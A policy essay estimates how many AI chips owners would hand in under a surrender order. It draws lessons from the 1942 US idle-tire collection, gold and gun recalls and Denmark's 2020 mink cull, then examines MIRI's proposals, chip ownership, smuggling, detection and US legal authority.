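The limit was five tires for each passenger car, four on the wheels and one spare. OPA called any others "idle tires." Henderson's agency explained the procedure in Victory (1942), the government's weekly war bulletin:

1. The owner chose the best five tires for each car and asked the Railway Express Agency, a parcel carrier, to collect the rest.
2. Railway Express sent them to a government warehouse. It had 23,000 reception points and had trained 50,000 employees for the job.
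3. Appraisers valued the tires using official ceiling prices. For a used tire, the price depended on the depth of the tread at its shallowest point.
4. The owner copied the serial numbers of the five remaining tires onto the gasoline application and certified that there were no others.
5. Most motorists took the form to a local schoolhouse, where registration was due to start on November 9. In the East, where OPA already rationed gasoline, 7.2 million motorists had to send new forms to their local rationing boards.
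6. The registrar or board detached part of the form and gave it back to the owner as a tire inspection record, which the owner had to produce at later inspections.

Owners had to hand over their tires before they knew how much they would be paid. Railway Express employees could not quote a price, because new tires came in thousands of sizes, brands and grades. The Office of Price Administration's price list, *Tires. Idle tire purchase plan* (1942), ran to 60 pages. New Zealand's police later handled this better by having an assessor price each gun in front of its owner. The ceiling prices also prevented people who had bought tires to resell in a shortage from making the profit they had hoped for.

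Owners could lawfully transfer a usable idle tire only to the government, according to a Massachusetts newspaper notice reproduced in Norwood Historical Society's *Idle Tires Must Be Put to Work to Help Win the War*. They therefore could not avoid the official price by selling to a neighbor. Tires beyond repair went to scrap dealers. The rules exempted tires for taxis, rental cars and government cars, as well as stock that dealers had reported. The government would also buy truck tires and inner tubes, but owners did not have to sell those.

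### Gasoline as the penalty

The Office of Price Administration (OPA) enforced the limit through its gasoline rules, *Ration Order No. 5C, Mileage Rationing*. The order made it an offense to use gasoline in a car while owning a sixth tire, but not simply to own one. A person who gave up driving could apparently have kept extra tires without breaking this rule.

Few people were in a position to do that. The basic ration allowed 2,880 miles of driving a year, according to NAB (1942), the broadcasters' trade association. At the 15 miles per gallon that OPA assumed, that was 192 gallons. Drivers with long trips to work could apply for more, and they had the most to lose from a refusal.

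OPA rationed gasoline to save tires. Its order quoted a presidential committee that had called gasoline rationing "wholly a measure of rubber saving." The committee wanted to reduce the average car's mileage to 5,000 miles a year so that its tires would last, and gasoline was easier to control than driving. Boats, farm machinery and other machines that didn't wear out tires could get fuel almost without restriction, though the order prohibited people from transferring that fuel to a car.

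Gas stations had a reason to enforce the rules too. A station had to hand over coupons for every gallon it restocked, so an owner who sold gasoline without collecting coupons would eventually run out. OPA could therefore concentrate on issuing coupons and checking the accounts of the businesses that collected them, rather than watching each of the country's 27 million cars.

On paper, the penalties resembled those for gold in 1933. A motorist who knowingly made a false statement on the form faced a fine of up to $10,000 and up to ten years in prison. But the gold order, displayed on posters in post offices, was much easier to disobey, because people could break it by doing nothing, and many probably did. A motorist with a sixth tire had until a fixed date to declare it, stop driving or sign a false statement on a government form that listed five serial numbers.

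To keep motorists from putting extra tires in a relative's name, OPA also barred them from using gasoline if anyone in the household related to them by blood, marriage or adoption owned an idle tire. Drivers who received a supplemental ration had to certify their tires again each time they applied to renew it, which for the heaviest users was every three months.

The method worked especially well for tires because a tire is of little use without gasoline. Someone who hid a spare and then lost their gasoline ration would have had no use for the tire until the war ended. AI chips similarly depend on electricity, but a hidden gold coin does not depend on any other product.

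### What the forms could miss

Local boards planned to check that each eastern motorist had listed the serial numbers properly and had certified owning no more than five tires per car. If a form listed more, the board would keep the inspection record and ask the motorist to return the ration book. On November 22 the boards were to search their files for people who had a ration but had not sent in the new form. Motorists who did not respond faced an investigation and could not get gasoline or replacement tires.

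These checks could find people who admitted to having too many tires or who never applied, but not a motorist who listed five and hid a sixth. The serial numbers made the sixth tire harder to use, because an inspector could later compare the tires on the car with the recorded numbers. But OPA let owners write down a tire's brand if its number had worn away, and one old tire could then easily have passed for another.

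It is impossible to calculate how many people hid tires or what share complied, because the forms listed only declared tires and nobody had counted the spares before the plan began. *Victory* described the first tires moving toward the warehouses in late October, too early for a meaningful count. The $150 million fund gives a rough idea of how many tires officials were prepared to buy. At an average of $10 each, it would have paid for 15 million, or more than one for every two cars, although part of the money was for truck tires.

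The plan did produce a stockpile. Judge Goodman, who heard a later lawsuit against a California warehouse company, recounted that by March 1943 a federal corporation had accumulated enough tires in Sacramento to need commercial storage. This is evidence that many people complied, but it is little help in estimating how many did not. The case for this kind of enforcement therefore depends mainly on its design, which reached nearly every car owner without a search or a register and gave them all a reason to respond within weeks.

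### Denmark's order to kill every mink

Danish officials first found the coronavirus on a mink farm on June 17, 2020. They killed the animals there and began testing other farms, according to the European Commission, which reviewed Denmark's compensation under EU state aid rules. By September 18 they had found infections on 20 farms. By early November there had been outbreaks on hundreds of farms, and officials had found mutated strains in people. They feared that one of these strains might make future vaccines less effective.

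On November 4 Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers had to kill all the mink in the country. Denmark was the world's largest exporter of mink fur. Reuters put the herd at about 17 million animals, while the Oudtshoorn Courant (2021), a South African newspaper, reported 15 million.

Danish law allowed the authorities to kill mink on infected farms and in the zones around them, but not to order the killing of healthy mink anywhere else. When this became clear, the government tried to rush a bill through parliament, but it could not get the three-quarters majority needed to skip the normal timetable. Buttler (2020), in *Denmark’s mink-cull law is dead*, reported on November 11 that the attempt had failed. By then, millions of mink had already been slaughtered.

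Most of the animals had already been killed when Parliament passed a law in December 2020 that banned mink farming until January 1, 2022. By the end of that month, eight weeks after the press conference, the herd was gone, and the law kept farmers from starting again.

### Why nearly every farmer complied

Denmark's mink cull involved far fewer owners than any of the gun surrenders. Fifty officials making twenty calls each could have reached all 1,000 farms in a day. Farms needed environmental and other permits, and the testing program had already given the authorities a reason to visit them. The average farm had 15,000 to 17,000 mink, which needed feeding every day and were kept in sheds that the farmer could not move. A farmer could hardly have hidden them for a month, let alone for decades, as people did with gold.

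Estimates of the mink herd disagreed, but this also mattered less because officials could check compliance by seeing whether a farmer's cages were empty. An inspector could check the racks in a large data center in much the same way.

The order's timing made it easier to obey, because farmers normally kill most of their mink for fur in November and keep only the breeding animals through the winter. Many of the animals would therefore have been killed anyway, but the order also destroyed the breeding stock, and with it the farmers' ability to produce fur in later years.

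Farmers outside the infection zones also thought they had no choice. The prime minister had told them on national television that they must kill their mink, and many had done so before they could have learned that the order had no legal basis. Their compliance is good evidence that people will follow a clear instruction from a government they trust during an emergency, but it does not show how many would have killed healthy animals if they had known they could refuse.

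The mink cull was also irreversible. Frederick Campbell's gold bars were still in a bank vault when a judge ruled that the wrong official had ordered their surrender. A Danish farmer who won the same argument could only have claimed money, because the mink were dead, including stock that some breeders had spent many years developing. Fast compliance is useful in an epidemic, but it leaves the courts little time to stop an unlawful order.

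### What the commission of inquiry found

A parliamentary committee began planning an inquiry on November 11, 2020, a week after the press conference. The resulting Mink Commission reported on June 30, 2022. Its main conclusions, according to The Copenhagen Post's *PM’s conduct was “grossly misleading and clearly illegal”*, were that the Prime Minister's Office had grossly misled mink breeders and the public and had given the authorities clearly illegal instructions.

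According to a paper from Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the decision to kill the mink violated the principle that officials may act only where the law authorizes them. In announcing it, the authorities also broke their duty to tell the truth, because they told farmers of an obligation that did not exist.

The commission nevertheless concluded that Frederiksen had not knowingly broken the law, according to Bloomberg's *Danish Premier ‘Grossly Misled’ the Public on Mink Culling, Probe Finds* (2022). It called her statement "objectively" misleading, meaning that it was false whatever she believed at the time. Officials, including some at the ministry responsible for mink farming, had checked a draft of her introduction before the press conference. But according to the Danish news site Nordsøposten, the commission found that this check by relatively junior staff was not enough to excuse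 what followed.

According to the inquiry, the Danish government hurriedly drafted a statement, sent it around the ministries and announced it, and no one with enough authority stopped it. The order could go wrong without anyone conspiring against the mink farmers. The same could happen with any surrender order that a government prepares in a few days.

The commission had no power to decide whether Frederiksen should face legal consequences. Under the Danish constitution, only parliament can judge whether ministers are responsible for breaking the law, as a committee noted in Folketinget's *Beretning nr. 24*. Parliament reprimanded her but did not seek to impeach her. This gives owners little reason to rely on political accountability to deter unlawful orders, although the government did compensate the mink farmers.

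### Payment for income until 2030

Denmark's constitution requires full compensation when the state expropriates property. In January 2021 the government and several other parties agreed to pay up to 18.8 billion kroner to mink breeders and related businesses, according to The Local's *Denmark to spend billions on compensation deal for mink farmers* (2021). They could not give an exact cost because officials still had to assess each claim.

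Business Recorder's *Denmark to pay billions over virus shutdown of mink industry* (2021) reports that between 10.9 billion and 11.9 billion kroner was for the cull. That is roughly 640 to 700 kroner an animal if there were 17 million mink. The rest was to help farmers move into other work. Reuters reported that the agreement covered idle machinery and lost revenue until 2030, so breeders would receive money for fur they had not yet produced.

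This was much more generous than Britain's treatment of its handgun dealers, who got nothing for lost profits and failed to persuade the European Court of Human Rights that they should. The Danish approach is defensible because a mink farm's cages and sheds are worth little if nobody can keep mink, and a breeder paid only for that year's pelts would still have lost a business.

Compensation for lost future income is hard to set because nobody can observe what a business would have earned. Suppose a farm sells 15,000 pelts a year at 250 kroner each and spends 200 kroner to produce each one. Its profit is 750,000 kroner a year, or 6.75 million over nine years, ignoring interest. If a valuer instead assumes a price of 275 kroner, which is 10 percent higher, the nine-year profit and the payment based on it rise by 50 percent, to about 10.1 million. Neither the farmer nor the government can prove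 what pelts would have sold for in 2028.

Paying for both equipment and lost income can also compensate an owner twice. A working farm's sheds are valuable because they help to produce income, so if the state pays their full value and then all the income the farm would have earned with them, it pays for the sheds again. To avoid this, valuers have to subtract the cost of the equipment from the future income, along with the cost of feed and wages that the farmer no longer has to pay.

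Courthouse News reported that the finance ministry had raised its estimate of the cost to 29.5 billion kroner, or about $4.2 billion. That is 57 percent more than the maximum in the 2021 agreement, and about 5,000 kroner for every person in Denmark. It was still the official figure in April 2024, when The Local (2024) reported new criticism of the valuations.

Zetland, a Danish online newspaper, criticized the official pelt valuations, finding that they might give breeders an average of 8 million kroner more than they would have earned by selling the skins. The Local reported that this could make the scheme 50 percent more expensive than it would have been with accurate valuations. The two figures don't match exactly, though both imply a possible overpayment of billions of kroner. Overpaying 1,000 breeders by 8 million kroner each would total 8 billion and raise the scheme's cost by about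 37 percent. A 50 percent increase would require around 1,230 claimants.

Zetland had also described how mink breeders gained influence over the amounts that other breeders received. A government may need people from the industry to value a specialized business, since few others know what a good breeding mink is worth. But if those people or their friends have claims of their own, they have an interest in high valuations. Søren Egge Rasmussen, a member of parliament whose party had criticized the rising cost, complained that the compensation had "run wild" and that making taxpayers pay for it was unjust.

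Denmark knew more about the property it ordered people to give up than almost any of the governments that recalled guns, yet it greatly underestimated the cost. Britain knew less about its handguns and paid far less than the £150 million it had forecast. A government can use a register to estimate the number of claims but not their size, which is much harder to predict when it pays for future income than when it pays for a used pistol.

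The farmers' position also helps explain why so much of the argument was about money. A Canadian gun owner who thought the government's price was too low could keep the rifle and wait. Danish breeders could not realistically keep their mink, so they could improve the outcome only by seeking a higher valuation afterward. By then the Danish government had already destroyed the animals and promised compensation, so it could no longer save money by changing its mind.

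## AI chips: who holds them and how many would be handed in

No government has ordered private owners to give up AI chips, so there is no compliance rate. An estimate of how many would be handed in has to start from who owns the chips and how easily officials could find them. Most are in data centers, which would be at least as hard to hide as the farms in Denmark's 2020 mink cull. Governments know much less about who owns the rest, and some of those owners would have good reasons to keep their chips.

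### Monitor, dismantle or register

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted there in November 2025 would require a coalition led by the United States and China to ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 at the time.

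The coalition would also ban anyone from training an AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would have to approve any training above 10^22. The limit on clusters is meant to make these training limits enforceable. The notes to a closely related draft treaty, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain why MIRI chose 16. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, so someone just below the threshold could still run small experiments. Reaching 10^24, the level above which training would be banned, would take two years.

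Very few hobbyists own 16 H100s, so the threshold also spares nearly all of them. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, and MIRI expects enforcing even 16 to be a challenge. MIRI leaves open lowering the limit to 8.

Owners would keep title to their chips. A large data center could stay where it was, with inspectors checking that it did only permitted work, such as running existing AI models. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Governments would not have to buy any chips, though one could presumably offer to buy a small cluster that was awkward to move. Governments would also know where the chips were, so they could destroy them more easily if a country kept violating the treaty.

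MIRI wants the chips in known places because inspectors can't yet monitor them reliably from a distance. In its notes, MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that secure controls built into the chips would take two to five years to develop. Once those controls are developed, owners might be able to keep small clusters on their own premises.

David Krueger proposes dismantling the AI supply chain and would leave no advanced chips running. Destroying the chips would spare governments decades of monitoring, and a country that changed its mind would have to rebuild first. But owners would lose all use of their property. A government would probably have to buy them out, and owners would have much more reason to hold chips back than under MIRI's plan.

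The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a milder proposal called Plan A in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which supports the plan, explains that chip factories, chip buyers and the data centers that house the chips would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Plan A does not include a general surrender, but its register would make a later one easier to enforce. New Zealand and Canada lacked such a register for most of the guns they banned.

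These proposals differ in what they require, so the estimates below count a chip as handed in if its owner either gives it up or declares it and puts it under monitoring.

### Liberty and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and hurt the industry and financial markets. They point out that people could still use existing models and develop specialized applications such as self-driving cars. This is only a partial answer, because the biggest loss would be the better general models that nobody could build, possibly for decades. Their case depends on the view that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, so someone who thinks the risk is much smaller will find these sacrifices too great.

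They also concede that governments could abuse central chip facilities and the power to track researchers. They suggest limiting the abuse of inspection powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control among countries. They argue that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence and leave control of it to "perhaps 1-10 individuals." But a government could misuse its powers even if nobody was close to building superintelligence, so this argument will mainly persuade people who already accept the forecast.

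Critics of Plan A have called it an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon." Astral Codex Ten answers by comparing it to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must also register and accept inspections. The blog guesses that, ranked by how annoying their regulations are, Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th. It adds that in January 2026 the US government made chipmakers verify the identity of their customers, and of those customers' own customers, as part of a policy that allowed some sales to China.

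The comparison with Xanax is reasonable for chip factories and the biggest cloud companies, but the same essay notes that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. Inspecting a few registered companies takes far less intrusive policing than looking for property that many people are hiding. Plan A mostly involves inspecting companies, but MIRI's plan would apply even to a cluster of 17 chips and would sometimes require searches for hidden ones, so the liberty objection is stronger against it. Even so, police looking for half a million dollars' worth of servers would have little reason to search ordinary homes.

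Under Plan A, nobody would have to give up a phone or laptop. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on such devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, governments might tax them or require chips that can't train AI. After 2030, companies also would not be allowed to train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this is a loss of freedom.

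Some critics think such strong measures should wait until the danger is clearer. The blog answers that the measures will be delayed anyway, since even in Plan A's own scenario politicians take no interest before 2028 or 2029. By then a government would have many more chips to find.

### Twenty million and growing

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. About 16 million of these were running, assuming installation takes three months. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also puts the number of individual chips at roughly 20 million, but the match is a coincidence, since some chips are weaker than an H100 and others much stronger.

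Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that total AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it supplies to Google, a tenth of all the capacity the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. But if the total computing power of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 350 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. A recall that missed 1 percent of this would miss 3.5 million, compared with 200,000 at the end of 2025.

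Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates these figures from company revenue, prices and press reports. Its ranges mostly run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. It leaves out smaller chipmakers and does not subtract retired chips. It converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their maximum speed at one kind of arithmetic, so the numbers only roughly match what the chips can do in practice. Even so, the uncertainty is much smaller than for New Zealand's banned guns, where the highest estimate was more than four times the lowest. A government could reduce it by ordering the manufacturers to hand over their sales records.

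### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The next-largest owners are far smaller. Epoch AI's methodology estimates that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents and Elon Musk's AI company xAI had about 550,000. The figures for China in the table below follow from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. The last row is the 20 million minus the other rows.

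| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.2 million | 71% |
| Chinese owners, from legal imports and domestic production | about 1.2 million | 6% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| Chinese owners, from smuggling | about 660,000 | 3% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Tesla | 120,000 | under 1% |
| Everyone else | about 2.4 million | 12% |

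The last group, which holds about 12 percent of the total, includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects in countries such as France and Canada, other businesses, universities and individuals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not fully break this group down. Universities and individuals outside China probably hold much less than 12 percent, because the group also includes entire cloud companies.

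Many of the best-known AI developers own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, so an order to surrender chips would apply mainly to the companies they rent from. An AI company that opposed the order could sue or lobby, but it could not hide chips in Amazon's data centers.

An order from one country would cover only part of the stock. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI. If those shares hold for the 20 million H100-equivalents, US law could reach about 14.4 million of them, leaving 5.6 million outside it.

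### Finding them

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, and an official could visit all of them in a few months. But as of early 2026, its map of such sites covered less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest is in other large sites and in the small clusters that matter most for compliance.

Large sites are easy to spot partly because they use so much electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus data center needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 households. Even the smaller sites that Epoch AI tracks have capacities close to 50 megawatts, enough for a small city. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment use about 1.5 kilowatts, so a cluster of 16 uses about 24 kilowatts, as much as 20 households. A power company might easily mistake a cluster of that size for a small business.

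The table shows each cluster's electricity use, how long it would need to reach the threshold for MIRI's training ban, and how easily MIRI thinks governments could find it. The times assume that every cluster runs as efficiently as the 16-chip example, which is optimistic for the largest clusters.

| Cluster, in H100s | Electricity | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
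| 16 | 24 kilowatts | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 150 kilowatts | 4 months | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |

Clusters of about 1,000 chips are the most worrying, because they could exceed the training limit in less than two weeks and governments might not be able to find them.

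Sales records would help more at this size than satellite pictures or electricity bills. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that governments require owners to report every cluster above the threshold, follow the distributors' financial records and interview the technicians who build data centers. Lenders could help too, because some owners have used their chips as collateral. New Zealand's police had no comparable sources of information for ordinary semi-automatic rifles.

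A sales record shows only where a chip went first, and Nvidia sells many of its chips through server manufacturers and distributors. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own check of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. If that is right, Nvidia knew who had bought the chips, yet more than a third of them were unaccounted for. Epoch AI includes the gap among its possible smuggling cases, though nobody has established in court that the chips went to China.

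MIRI would have governments make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case somebody bought loose chips and assembled them into a cluster, but it would not require every chip to be registered. MIRI doesn't expect many loose chips to be unaccounted for once inspectors have cataloged the clusters. That may be too optimistic, given how many chips smugglers have already moved.

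### Why large owners would probably comply

A company like Microsoft would find it very hard to keep a data center secret, because thousands of employees, suppliers, auditors and lenders know about its equipment and any of them could report it. It would also gain little from hiding chips, since it makes money by renting them to customers or running its own services on them, which it can't do on a large scale in secret. Under MIRI's plan, it could keep earning money from permitted work if it cooperated, and refusing would put its other businesses at risk.

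The penalty therefore need not be severe to deter the largest companies, as long as officials enforce it. Denmark's mink farmers and the owners of registered guns in Canberra also had little hope of going unnoticed, and nearly all complied.

Large owners might still fight the order in court, as Frederick Campbell did over his gold. A company with billions of dollars of chips would have far more reason to sue than someone with a $200 bump stock. But it could declare its chips on time and contest the law or the payment afterward, so a lawsuit would not necessarily reduce compliance. Delay would be more of a problem if a court suspended the order while it considered the case.

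Smaller cloud companies are harder to predict. Their chips may be most of what they own, and a company deep in debt could lose everything if monitoring drove its customers away. MIRI's plan would let such a company keep its chips and rent them out for permitted work, which removes one reason to resist. But many rifle owners in New York and Connecticut seem not to have registered guns they could have kept, some for fear of confiscation. Chip owners would have the same fear, especially since MIRI says one benefit of putting chips in known places is that they would be easier to destroy.

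### Why some owners would hold back

A chip is small and expensive. An H100 cost $34,000 when Nvidia released it, and an owner can move it to another building or across a border. Smuggling to China gives some idea of how often people take chips across borders when the price is high enough.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure draws on two estimates. The first, about 530,000, comes from adding up chips that prosecutors and reporters said had gone missing and guessing what share of all smuggling had come to light. The second, about 700,000, comes from multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by how much each seemed to sell. The rough agreement is reassuring, but both estimates depend heavily on guesses. The share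 of smuggling that had come to light, for example, could be anything from 10 to 80 percent.

Trade statistics give some independent evidence of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

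The known cases suggest that companies would be a bigger problem than individuals. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for roughly 250,000. One is Megaspeed's alleged shortfall. In the other, US prosecutors have accused several employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting up to $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment. Small schemes may make up a larger share of the true total, because large ones are more likely to attract attention, but a government would still be wrong to concentrate on hobbyists.

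Smuggled chips have sold for about one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a government offers $34,000 for an H100 and a smuggler would pay $68,000. If the only penalty is losing the chip, selling to the smuggler pays better on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 50 percent. A fine of twice the chip's official price, like the penalty for gold in 1934, lowers that threshold to 25 percent. Epoch AI's central guess is that 25 percent of diverted chips have been discovered, often only after the chips were gone. A fine of that size would barely deter a seller even if everyone who was discovered were punished, and some escape punishment.

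Chip prices after a surrender order would depend on how many countries joined. If the United States acted alone, it would remove a large part of the world's supply, and owners could expect buyers abroad to pay more for the remaining chips. Some owners would export their chips before the order took effect, which might be legal and would reduce the number of chips covered by it without reducing the danger. If nearly every country joined, law-abiding buyers would disappear, and the price would depend on how much a few secret projects were willing to pay.

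A quick deadline would leave less time to hide chips. MIRI has considered giving owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents 10 days to comply, owners of more than 10,000 another 30 days, and owners of smaller clusters longer still. This would match the deadlines to the number of inspectors, but MIRI recognizes that it would also give governments more time to hide chips. A private owner with 500 chips would also have more than a month's warning. It would be better to require every owner to report immediately and leave only the physical moves for later, since a report takes a day and moving servers may require new buildings.

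Governments could be the most dangerous holdouts, because a secret state project would have the help of the police, from whom a private owner would have to hide chips. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Each might then keep some back as insurance, even if both would prefer an agreement that everyone obeyed. Inspectors could visit declared sites, but only intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections would reveal undeclared ones.

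### Whether a hidden chip keeps its value

AI chips normally lose value much faster than gold coins, which contained as much gold in 1974 as in 1933. Epoch AI found that, for Nvidia's designs since the V100, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last leading model trained on it was 3.9 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, a new chip would offer four times as much computing power per dollar after five years, so a buyer would value an old chip that had cost $34,000 at perhaps $8,500, even if it still worked perfectly.

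This loss of value depends on owners being able to buy something better. Under MIRI's plan, factories could continue to make chips, but inspectors would track each new one. Someone who wanted to train a model in secret could not easily get the latest chip and might pay a high price for an old one. If governments also closed the factories, as Krueger proposes, nobody would make better chips, and a hidden H100 would lose value only as it wore out or as demand fell. Stricter rules on new chips would therefore help hidden chips keep their value, as gold does.

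Unlike gold, AI chips wear out, though there is no agreement on how long they last beyond several years. An owner also needs working servers, cooling and replacement parts, and a manufacturer could refuse to repair equipment that was not on the register. These problems would gradually reduce what a hidden cluster could do. They would matter less to an owner who left the chips switched off and waited for the law to change, as some bump stock owners did successfully.

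Electricity is a weak constraint on small clusters. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, running 16 H100s all year would cost about $21,000, or 4 percent of the purchase price. In 1942 the US government could make a hidden tire useless by refusing its owner gasoline. Cutting off electricity to a 16-chip cluster would be difficult because it uses no more power than 20 homes, but the electricity supply would be a good place to intervene for 10,000 chips.

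A hidden chip may also become more dangerous as it ages. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by about a factor of three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for two years, 16 chips could do what had taken 144, and a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below 2 to be equally strict. This is why MIRI also wants to restrict AI research, which would be harder to police than chips. Without those restrictions, a chip could remain a threat after losing most of its market value.

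### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that every country joins and the eligible stock is 20 million H100-equivalents. In this example, large sites hold 95 percent of the stock, or 19 million, and their owners hand in 99 percent of that. The other 1 million are elsewhere, and half of them are handed in.

Owners then hand in 18.81 million H100-equivalents from the large sites and 500,000 from elsewhere, a total of 19.31 million. That compliance rate, 96.6 percent, is higher than for almost any gun surrender, but 690,000 H100-equivalents are missing, 190,000 from the large sites and 500,000 from elsewhere.

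The assumption that large sites hold 95 percent of the chips may be too high. The large owners named in the earlier table, including the legal Chinese stock, hold about 85 percent. The other 15 percent are smuggled chips and chips held by everyone else. Some of these are surely in large sites too, but nobody knows how many. The next table shows how the result changes with each assumption.

| Scenario | Compliance | H100-equivalents missing |
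|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 96.6% | 690,000 |
| Compliance outside large sites rises to 90% | 98.6% | 290,000 |
| Compliance at large sites rises to 99.9% | 97.4% | 519,000 |
| Large sites hold only 85% of the stock | 91.7% | 1.67 million |
| The stock grows to 52 million | 96.6% | 1.79 million |

The 5 percent of chips outside large sites accounts for nearly three-quarters of the missing chips, so extra effort there would help most. That effort would also be manageable. If those 1 million H100-equivalents were in clusters of 16 to 100, there would be 10,000 to 62,500 clusters, and New Zealand's police handled more than 36,000 transactions in their gun buyback.

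Nearly all large data centers would probably comply fully and a few not at all, which would account for the 1 percent of chips missing from large sites. A site with 190,000 H100-equivalents is too big to hide, so if one stayed outside the system, a government would almost certainly be protecting it, and better record-keeping would not bring it in.

### What the missing chips could do

The 690,000 missing H100-equivalents are more than xAI owned at the end of 2025, when it was training some of the world's leading models. If they ran together for three months at half speed, they could perform about 5,000 times as many operations as MIRI's training ban allows. But no private owner could conceal this, because the chips would need about a gigawatt of electricity, more than three times what Colossus used in March 2025.

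At the other extreme, people could hold the same chips in about 43,000 sets of 16. No set would break MIRI's limit, so these chips would be left out of the compliance rate. Joining them over the internet to train one model would be difficult. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run of this kind was only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model.

The main danger lies between these extremes. The missing chips could make up 690 clusters of 1,000, each able to break the training ban in 12 days and small enough that governments might not find it. To be sure that fewer than 1,000 of the 20 million chips were missing, a government would need a compliance rate above 99.995 percent, which no government achieved with gold or guns. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5 percent of chips, which would leave 300,000 missing.

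A recall would still stop the largest training runs by taking 19 million H100-equivalents out of unmonitored use, and the owner of a hidden cluster could do far less than the biggest companies can today. MIRI's limit is deliberately low, since many models from 2025 took only a few times 10^24 operations to train. Someone who thinks the danger begins at a much larger scale could tolerate hundreds of hidden clusters, but anyone who shares MIRI's view has to rely on inspections, informants and research restrictions to deal with the chips that a recall would miss.

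These estimates assume that every country takes part. If only the United States issued the order, and owners there complied at the same 96.6 percent rate, about 500,000 H100-equivalents in the country would not be handed in. Another 5.6 million would remain abroad, where the order would not apply.

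## What US law would allow and require for AI chips

An order to surrender AI chips that applied only in the United States would still cover most of the world's AI computing power. Congress could issue such an order, but a president acting alone probably could not today. If Congress did, most of the legal argument would be about whether the government had to pay the owners and how much.

### What became of the 1933 power

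Presidents were unsure of their power over gold from the start. Before Roosevelt took office, Herbert Hoover considered using section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act to close the banks. His attorney general thought there was only a "shoe string" on which to base such an order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Congress granted the authority on March 9, 1933. The House had no copies of the bill, so the Speaker read a draft aloud, and members passed it after 38 minutes of debate.

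In 1941 Congress added to section 5(b) a power to seize foreign property permanently. The section still covered only precious metals, banking, foreign exchange and property in which a foreigner had an interest, so no president could have used it to collect Americans' trucks or radios. In 1977 Congress limited the section to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for other emergencies.

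Before using IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over a threat with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act (NEA)*, 2025). A secret Chinese AI project could plausibly qualify, but an American company training a dangerous model in Texas would be harder to describe as a foreign threat.

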